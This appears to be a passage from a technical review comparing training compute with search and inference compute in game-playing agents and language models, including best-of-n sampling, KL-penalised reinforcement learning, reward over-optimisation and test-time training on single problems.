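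A designer can also use the exchange rate to divide compute between training and search. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, training 1% more reduces the search needed for a given strength by about 1.18%. Extra training therefore reduces total compute until training uses about 1.18 times as much compute as all the agent's later searches together. If the agent will make 100 times as many decisions, it should train about 8 times as much and search about a twelfth as much at each decision. This assumes that the rate stays constant, and Jones fitted it to one game on one board size.

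A fixed network eventually gains less from more search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, then rated its play with different amounts of search in games against the program Stockfish. Each rating comes from 100 games.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
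| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

At the two largest settings, the program ran several searches at once, which saves time but may make each search slightly less useful. Even so, the last tenfold increase gained less than a third as much as the increase from 100 to 1,000. The performance of Jones's snapshots also levelled off with more search, as MuZero's did on Atari.

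Past that point, an agent can improve only through training. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with only 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more search.

### Training and thinking time in language models

A language model's stored policy gives the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model can use more computation at decision time by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by producing several answers and having a program select one.

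Estimates of how much extra inference computation makes up for less training computation vary more for language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on hard science questions. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many, which is close to the ratio in Hex.

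The rate looks much worse for reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to reason after they have learned to predict text. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics exam, using 100 times as much computation per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation per question.

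| Setting | Search or thinking that ten times more training replaces |
|---|---|
| Hex, all training | about 15-fold |
| Science questions, all training | about 14-fold |
| Mathematics exam, reinforcement learning only | about 3-fold |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of training compute, so a tenfold increase added little to the total. Ord estimates that going from o1 to its successor o3 may have raised the total by about a tenth. He argues that such increases become impractical once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training. He also summarises Jones's result as 1,000 times more search for 100 times less training, but Jones's own fit gives about 225 times more search.

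Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking is often more efficient for tasks that a model can already solve. But it objects that Ord's figure relies on few data points and that better training methods can change the rate considerably. Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so a high price per answer may not last.

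Knowing how much computation will be available per answer can change which model a developer should train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied this choice for repeated sampling, where the model succeeds if at least one of k answers is correct. A smaller model can produce more answers for the same money. Using 106 models of up to 901 million parameters, they found that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than usual. They then trained such models and confirmed that these models did better.

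The benefit of repeated sampling depends on how the model's successes are spread across questions. If a model answers every question correctly 10% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer. If it succeeds 20% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, its average is the same, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the questions. Both figures assume that someone can recognise the correct answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines a simplified mathematical model in which a reward estimate selects the answer. It concludes that extra sampling beats extra training when the estimate is good and the task is easy enough, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

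### Best-of-n and penalised reinforcement learning

Language models allow an unusually exact comparison of search and training, because the effect of each action is known. Adding a word to a text simply gives the longer text, so the agent needs no learned model of transitions. Only the reward is uncertain. Developers often estimate it with a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers. (If the language model uses outside tools or talks to a person, the next state is uncertain again.)

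We can treat the prompt x as the state and a complete answer y as one action. The base policy π(y|x) is the original model, and r(x,y) is the estimated reward. Best-of-n sampling is then a one-step search that draws n answers from π and returns the one with the highest estimated reward.

Let F(y) be the probability that a new answer from π scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n answers scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two answers have the same score, the search policy is therefore

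π_n(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence KL(π′, π) of the new policy π′ from the original model. The solution is MPO's formula again:

π_β(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β )

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives both distributions. Best-of-n improves the policy only for the current prompt and requires generating n answers each time. Training is meant to fit one network to the second distribution for all prompts, and the trained network then generates only one answer per prompt.

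Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while penalised reinforcement learning also uses their size. Suppose a model has three possible answers, A, B and C, in increasing order of score. In the table, the penalty in the last two columns is set so that all three improved policies diverge from the original by 0.53 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms).

| Answer | Original model | Best of 4 | Penalised, rewards 0, 1, 2 | Penalised, rewards 0, 1, 10 |
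|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 earns 1.28 on average and the penalised policy earns 1.32. When C is worth 10, the penalised policy chooses C more often and B less often, and earns 5.3 on average, compared with 4.0 for best-of-4.

### When the two nearly coincide

If every single answer is very unlikely, as is normal for long texts, we can describe an answer by its rank u = F(y), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the original model. The rank of the best of n answers has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the original model is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹), and the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

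log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had used it as the exact value. With two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.005 for n = 16 and δ = 0.00001.

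The density can also be written as n exp((n−1) log u), which is the solution of penalised reinforcement learning for a reward of log u with β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n and penalised reinforcement learning therefore give the same policy if each individual answer is very unlikely and the actual rewards are proportional to log u, plus a constant. For other rewards, the policies can differ, as in the three-answer example.

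A small change to best-of-n removes the need for this special reward. The program picks one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), instead of always returning the best one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the resulting policy approaches the penalised policy with β = λ, and that the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With enough samples, this search does for one prompt what an exact penalised update would do for all prompts, as in Sokota and colleagues' definition of update equivalence.

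Ordinary best-of-n can also approach the penalised policy as answers get longer, provided n grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the limit of the per-token divergence between the two when each token may depend on earlier ones. With a matching penalty, this limit is zero. A real program cannot increase n that fast, and a small difference per token can still add up to a large one over a long answer.

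### Over-optimising the reward estimate

Beirami and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which best-of-n balanced win rate and divergence at least as well as penalised reinforcement learning. The penalised formula gives the highest possible expected reward for its divergence, so a trained network that gets a lower expected reward than best-of-n at the same divergence has not reached that optimum. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it doesn't have to fit one network to all prompts.

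Both methods can go wrong if the reward estimate is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this by training small reward models on the judgements of a larger one, which stood in for people. As either method raised the score that a small model gave, the score from the larger model first rose and then fell.

Suppose the values of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these answers correctly. But one answer in 1,000 is worthless, and a flaw in the reward model gives it a score above 1. Best-of-n returns such an answer whenever it draws one.

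| n | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks at n = 31, while the estimated reward keeps rising.

Penalised reinforcement learning is more vulnerable than best-of-n to large errors in the score. Without the flaw, β = 1/17 would give about the same divergence as best-of-16. With the flaw, the penalised policy gives a flawed answer 8.5% of the time if the false score is 1.1, and 99% of the time if it is 1.5. The rate for best-of-16 is 1.6% in both cases, because best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. A stronger penalty would reduce the damage but also lose some of the real improvement.

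The theory is less developed for learned rewards than for true ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) says the divergence of best-of-n under an estimated reward is still largely unexplored, and derives bounds for the softened version.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

A program that can check its answers exactly doesn't have to rely on a learned reward, so it can spend far more computation on one problem. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies every step. If a long search fails to find a proof, AlphaProof trains on the problem itself:

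1. A language model writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. Promising variants lead to further ones, for hundreds of thousands in all.
2. Starting from the generally trained network, AlphaProof uses tree search to try to prove or disprove the problem and its variants.
3. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that it finds.
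4. AlphaProof repeats steps 2 and 3 until it proves the original problem or runs out of time.

Hubert and colleagues tested this on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
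| Training on the problem | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on the problem | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of this training.

The table doesn't compare search and training at equal compute. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours of search, each tenfold increase raised the share of Olympiad problems solved by about 4 percentage points. If that trend continued, 50 TPU days of search would solve about 52% and 500 would solve about 56%, only slightly less than training did. For the Putnam problems, the same calculation gives 48% and 53%, so search would be ahead of training at 50 days and behind it at 500. Gains from search often level off before then, which would make training look better, but these figures alone aren't enough to show whether that would happen here.

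The training's objective is local, to solve one problem, but its computation is not, because the variants are separate problems that a search from the original would never reach. AMBI also trains copied networks for the current state, but it starts all its simulations from that state.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to open research problems, where the aim is to find one answer better than any known. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains an open language model with 120 billion parameters on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per step. A run costs about $500. The method often starts a new attempt from an earlier solution, which it selects with a version of the PUCT rule that uses the best result so far instead of the average.

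Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which could favour safe attempts over risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[ exp(bR) ]

where R is the reward of an attempt. This gives each attempt a weight of exp(bR), divided by the average of exp(bR). The weight is exactly the factor by which penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/b would change that attempt's probability. As b grows, only the best attempts count. The method chooses b separately for each starting solution so as to limit the divergence from the current policy.

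One test of TTT-Discover was a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between their members occurs too often. The task is to find a function that proves an upper bound on a constant, and a smaller bound is better. TTT-Discover lowered the best human bound from 0.380927 to 0.380876. It also wrote code for a calculation on graphics processors that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry and 9,220 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model.

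That comparison equalises the number of attempts but not the computation, because training requires extra computation. TTT-Discover also builds on earlier solutions, so the gain over best-of-n doesn't come from training alone. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same search without training, and then with a written memory in place of training. The model periodically summarises which methods worked and which mistakes to avoid, and reads these notes before later attempts. The table combines their results with those of Yuksekgonul and colleagues for the same model on the Erdős problem and two inequalities.

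| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First inequality (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 25,600 | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| Search from earlier solutions | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| The same search with training | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| The same search with memory | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

On the two inequalities, building on earlier solutions accounted for more than half of the gain over best-of-n, and training added the rest. On the Erdős problem, the search did worse than best-of-n until it had training or memory. Memory beat training on all three problems and used 83 to 85% less computation in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The differences in score are small, though, and the scores with training come from the original paper, so chance variation between runs could explain the differences.

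Two other methods from October 2026 still use training but reduce the compute it takes by keeping the model that writes the solutions fixed. In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to suggest changes of strategy, which a larger model turns into complete programs. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to propose the search procedure itself. It reached 0.380919 on the Erdős problem with a fixed 9-billion-parameter model carrying out the search. The search procedures it found also worked with stronger models, so later searches can reuse them without repeating the training.
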